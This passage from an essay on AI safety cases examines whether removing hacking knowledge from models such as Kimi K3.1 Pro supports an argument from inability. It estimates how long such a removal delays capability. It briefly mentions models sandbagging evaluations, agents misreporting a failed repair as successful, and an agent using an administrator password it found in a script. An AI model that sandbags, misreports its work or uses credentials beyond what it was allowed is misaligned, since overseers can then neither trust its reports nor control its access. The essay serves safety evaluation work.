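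Failures that produce no useful error are another obstacle. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of the tasks in ordinary programs but only 6% of those in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel crash gives the agent very little information about what went wrong. Poor feedback probably explains only part of the gap, because Wang and colleagues give other reasons, including unpredictable memory and timing, and GPT-5.5 showed a much smaller difference (14% against 11%). Failures can also go unnoticed in ordinary administration. A service may start normally but read an old configuration file, and the agent will save a note that its repair worked.

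Rebuilding is hardest when the agent is allowed few mistakes. Suppose each of the five choices in the earlier example allows three attempts before an account locks. An agent that has to guess among eight options for each choice gets through one choice three times in eight, and through all five less than 1% of the time. An agent that knows enough to narrow each choice to two options always gets through. Removing the knowledge therefore makes a large difference, even though every wrong guess produces a clear error.

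The agent can avoid this limit if it can practise somewhere else. ExploitGym lets agents reset the target after a failed attempt, and anyone can install a copy of open-source software and experiment on it for as long as they like. A particular company's accounts and passwords are much harder to copy, so the agent still has to test guesses about those on the real system, where a guess can lock an account or alert someone.

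## When an argument from inability holds and when it lapses

An agent that fails a task during testing may succeed a month later if it has a manual, more time, or a copy of the software to practise on. Two 2024 papers state what the inability argument must assume about the time after the test.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

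Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber is an infant in an inability argument, a healthy adult in jail in a control argument, and someone who simply doesn't steal in a trustworthiness argument. They require an inability argument to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and lifts every restriction.

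### Four premises

For access skills, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Causing the harm takes certain skills.
2. Tests would reveal those skills if the model had them.
3. The model fails the tests by a comfortable margin.
4. Nothing that happens after the tests gives the model the skills.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out most of an argument from inability for cyberattacks. It starts with a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In its example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the next skill level, "cybersecurity apprentice".

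Nobody can test this on a real power station, so testers choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Ideally, the pass mark comes from experiments on how well people at each level do with only internet search.

A low score supports the second premise only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability and the model wasn't sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks helps with both problems, and Clymer and colleagues require that the model still fail after this training. They prefer training on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model happens to find, so failure after it is weaker evidence of inability.

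Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. This matters more than it might seem. If a developer is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, then the chance that all four hold is

$$0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the developer would have to be almost 99% sure of every premise.

### Where each route of return breaks the chain

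| Route of return | Premise it undermines | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed knowledge | 2 | Retrain on some of the removed facts, then test the others |
| Relearning by an outsider | 4 | Fine-tune as heavily as a real attacker would, then test |
| The developer's later training | 4 | Repeat the tests on each new version |
| Rebuilding at run time | 2 and 4 | Provide manuals, a practice machine and a large token budget |

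Most models unlearned with RMU would fail a test that requires fine-tuning first, because light training brings the hacking answers back, and the developer would learn this before release. But the testers' training has to be at least as good as an attacker's. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government might own a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen.

If an agent can rebuild a removed skill at run time, this undermines two premises. The second premise fails because a closed-book exam with a short time limit is the wrong test for an agent that will work with manuals and millions of tokens. The fourth fails because the task can supply the missing skill after the test. Clymer and colleagues anticipated part of this when they described a model that keeps training during use and draws on hundreds of conversations with biology professors to infer missing steps in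 making a biological weapon. An agent that saves notes could do something similar without any change to its weights.

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest risk models first, because a model that can't manage those probably can't manage anything harder. On the broken service, the easiest way in is to use the administrator's password from the colleague's script. An agent that couldn't log in with a password it had read couldn't do much administration either. So for this harm, the third premise is false of any useful agent, whatever skills its developer removed. An inability argument can work only for harms that require far more skill than administration does, such as taking control of a well-defended browser.

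Clymer and colleagues list unlearning under control arguments. They imagine a developer who regularly checks whether fine-tuning brings the dangerous facts back and, if it does, resets the system's memory or erases the facts again. The approach works only while the developer keeps the weights secure. They expect it to hold up even for very capable systems, because some attacks may be impossible without particular facts, for example about a server's operating system. That example looks weak for agents, because an agent already on the server can usually get the operating system's name and version with one command. The approach is more convincing for facts the agent can't look up in its environment, though Clymer and colleagues accept that many strategies don't depend on specific facts.

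### How developers have used the argument

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues observed that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument based on developers' own safety frameworks. It consists of a set of capability red lines and evidence that the model doesn't cross them.

OpenAI came fairly close to making the full argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b after trying and failing to train the model to the "High" level in hacking. Most of that effort went into reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues consider the failure of that kind of training weaker evidence of inability.

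Anthropic left cyber training out of Claude Opus 5 but also added classifiers that block suspicious requests, so its case for release is mainly a control argument rather than an argument from inability.

Moonshot makes a different argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparing the model with closed models already in use rather than with a fixed level of harm. According to Maier, the company also thinks hacking capability should spread gradually.

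### Why even a perfect removal wears off

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong at the time but weak in scalability. They expect the arguments to fail by the time AI can do half the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by value, because such systems would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which covers manipulation of people by AI systems, reaches the same conclusion and expects developers of advanced systems to need trustworthiness arguments instead.

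A simple model shows why a perfect removal doesn't prevent this. Suppose an attack becomes feasible at a fixed level of skill $H$. Models are now at $s_0$ and gain $g$ points a month as they improve in general, while the removal takes away $r$ points. The filtered models reach the dangerous level after $t$ months, where

$$s_0+g\,t-r=H\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{H-s_0}{g}+\frac{r}{g}$$

The first term is the time needed without the removal, and the removal adds $r/g$. If models gain 10 points a month and the removal lowers their score by 30, the delay is three months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the delay falls to six weeks.

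Perfect removal maximizes $r$, but $r$ can't exceed what the missing knowledge contributed to the skill. The rest of the skill comes from reading, reasoning and persistence, which the developer has to leave in the model and which keep improving.

The weak point of this model is that $r$ may not stay constant. In the experiments by Roland and colleagues, larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects. If $r$ grew as fast as the skill, the filtered models would never reach the dangerous level. However, those experiments measured how well models predict text when they have no manual to consult. Better agents get more out of manuals and error messages, which would make $r$ shrink.

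### Moonshot's removal as a delay

Moonshot's results allow a rough estimate for one real model. The company announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and launched K3.1 Pro 99 days (about 3.3 months) later, on 23 October. The interval is nearly the same if counted from the publication of the weights. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, 100 days later.

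On Moonshot's in-house exploit test, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro 81.0%, and the version without the removal 90.5%. Since the released model still beat its predecessor, the removal set Moonshot back by less than one release interval. If skill rose in a straight line between the two releases, it rose by 57.2 points in 99 days, and the delay is

$$\frac{r}{g}=\frac{90.5-81.0}{57.2/99}\approx 16\text{ days}$$

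A straight line probably understates the delay, because the last few points on a test are usually harder to gain than those in the middle. A common correction replaces each success rate $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near the top. The three scores become −0.69, 1.45 and 2.25, and the delay comes to

$$99\times\frac{2.25-1.45}{2.25+0.69}\approx 27\text{ days}$$

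So the best guess is two to four weeks, but this is very uncertain. If the test has 21 tasks, as the scores suggest, a rough 95% range for the effect of the removal is zero to about 30 points. On the straight-line estimate, 30 points would be about 52 days.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* on 16 October that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. It based this on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. So when a leading developer keeps its weights private, outsiders wait about half a year for an equally capable model they can download. Moonshot's removal delayed them by roughly a tenth of that time.

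Z.ai got a similar delay by waiting. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When one company removes skills from its model, a competitor may still release a model that has them, which can reduce the delay to zero. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model did better than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so an attacker interested in that kind of task had no reason to wait for Moonshot.

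### One benchmark near its ceiling

All of these estimates rest on a single test that Moonshot designed and ran. The version without the removal failed only about one task in ten, so the test had little room to show how much better it was. If a removal doubled a model's failure rate from 2% to 4%, 21 tasks would produce less than half an additional failure on average, and the test would almost certainly miss the difference. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

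Whether open models appear to have caught up with closed ones can depend on the benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of the closed models Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while the two closed models scored 78.0% and 76.5%.

ExploitBench also makes Moonshot's removal look less effective. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results, in which K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, about 20 points above GLM-5.3 but below three closed models that scored between 83% and 100%. On this test, Moonshot kept to its stated aim of not pushing the limit of what any model can do, but it released a more capable model than people could already download. No score is available for the version without the removal, so a delay can't be calculated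 from ExploitBench.

Even a harder benchmark gives an uncertain estimate if it is the only one used. NIST put a wider margin of error on K3's overall cyber capability than on other models' because the estimate came from ExploitBench alone, which has only 41 tasks. A hard enough test may also not exist yet. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough to measure the model.

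A score of zero can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a wide safety margin that may last only months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks. By July 2026, Mythos 5 was solving 47% of the challenges that Anthropic used.

### A worthwhile delay or false assurance

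People who favour removal can accept all this and still think it worth doing. Defenders can use a few weeks to find and fix flaws, and the effort of undoing a removal will deter some attackers. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to ITHome, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, so very few people can run the model on their own machines, let alone retrain it.

Open-weight developers also have few alternatives. They can't monitor requests or block accounts once other people run the model. A released model can still refuse requests, but users can train it not to, and some models rarely refuse anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it.

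Opponents of removal argue that it mostly hurts defenders. The Straits Times reports Moonshot's argument that open models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, including old, neglected systems. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. A determined attacker can retrain the model or download a different one, while a hospital's two-person IT department will probably use the weakened model it already has.

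People may also take "we removed the hacking data" to mean that the model can't hack. A company that believes this might give an agent broader permissions than it otherwise would, and end up less safe than if the developer had removed nothing.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that nobody can keep strong offensive AI out of the wrong hands any longer, and that organisations should prepare for it. A later result supports him. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, for about $1,000 each. Weakening the next open model would not remove that ability from GLM-5.3.

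Much of this disagreement depends on which other models are available. If a company is about to release the most capable open model in the world, removing its hacking and system-administration skills can delay everyone. If an equally good model is already out, the removal hinders defenders somewhat and attackers very little. Neither side needs to claim that the model is unable to hack, and the evidence on K3.1 Pro wouldn't support that claim.

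### Conditions under which the argument stands

For a specific harm that takes much more than ordinary administration, a developer can still make a reasonable inability argument under these conditions:

1. The developer keeps the weights private, so that outsiders can't retrain a copy. Goemans and colleagues think that an open release calls for more foresight, because the developer can't take the model offline.
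2. The tests show a margin, and the testers can see it shrinking. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing separate steps of an attack and easier versions of it, since those scores start to rise while the full attack is still at zero.
3. The testers first fine-tune the model for the task, then give it everything it could have in use, including manuals, a practice machine, saved notes and a budget of tens of millions of tokens.
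4. The developer repeats the tests after any further training, however harmless the training data looks, and after any large change to the agent's tools, memory or budget.

Developers are probably most tempted to skip the last of these, because the previous result still looks valid. Suppose Moonshot had decided that a model scoring below 50% on its exploit test was safe. K3 would have passed by nearly 17 points. After one round of further training, it scored 81%, even though Moonshot had taken the security data out.

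*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues ask for two written procedures, one for revising the case when circumstances change and one for taking the model offline quickly if the case fails. They add that a developer has strong incentives not to use the shutdown procedure.
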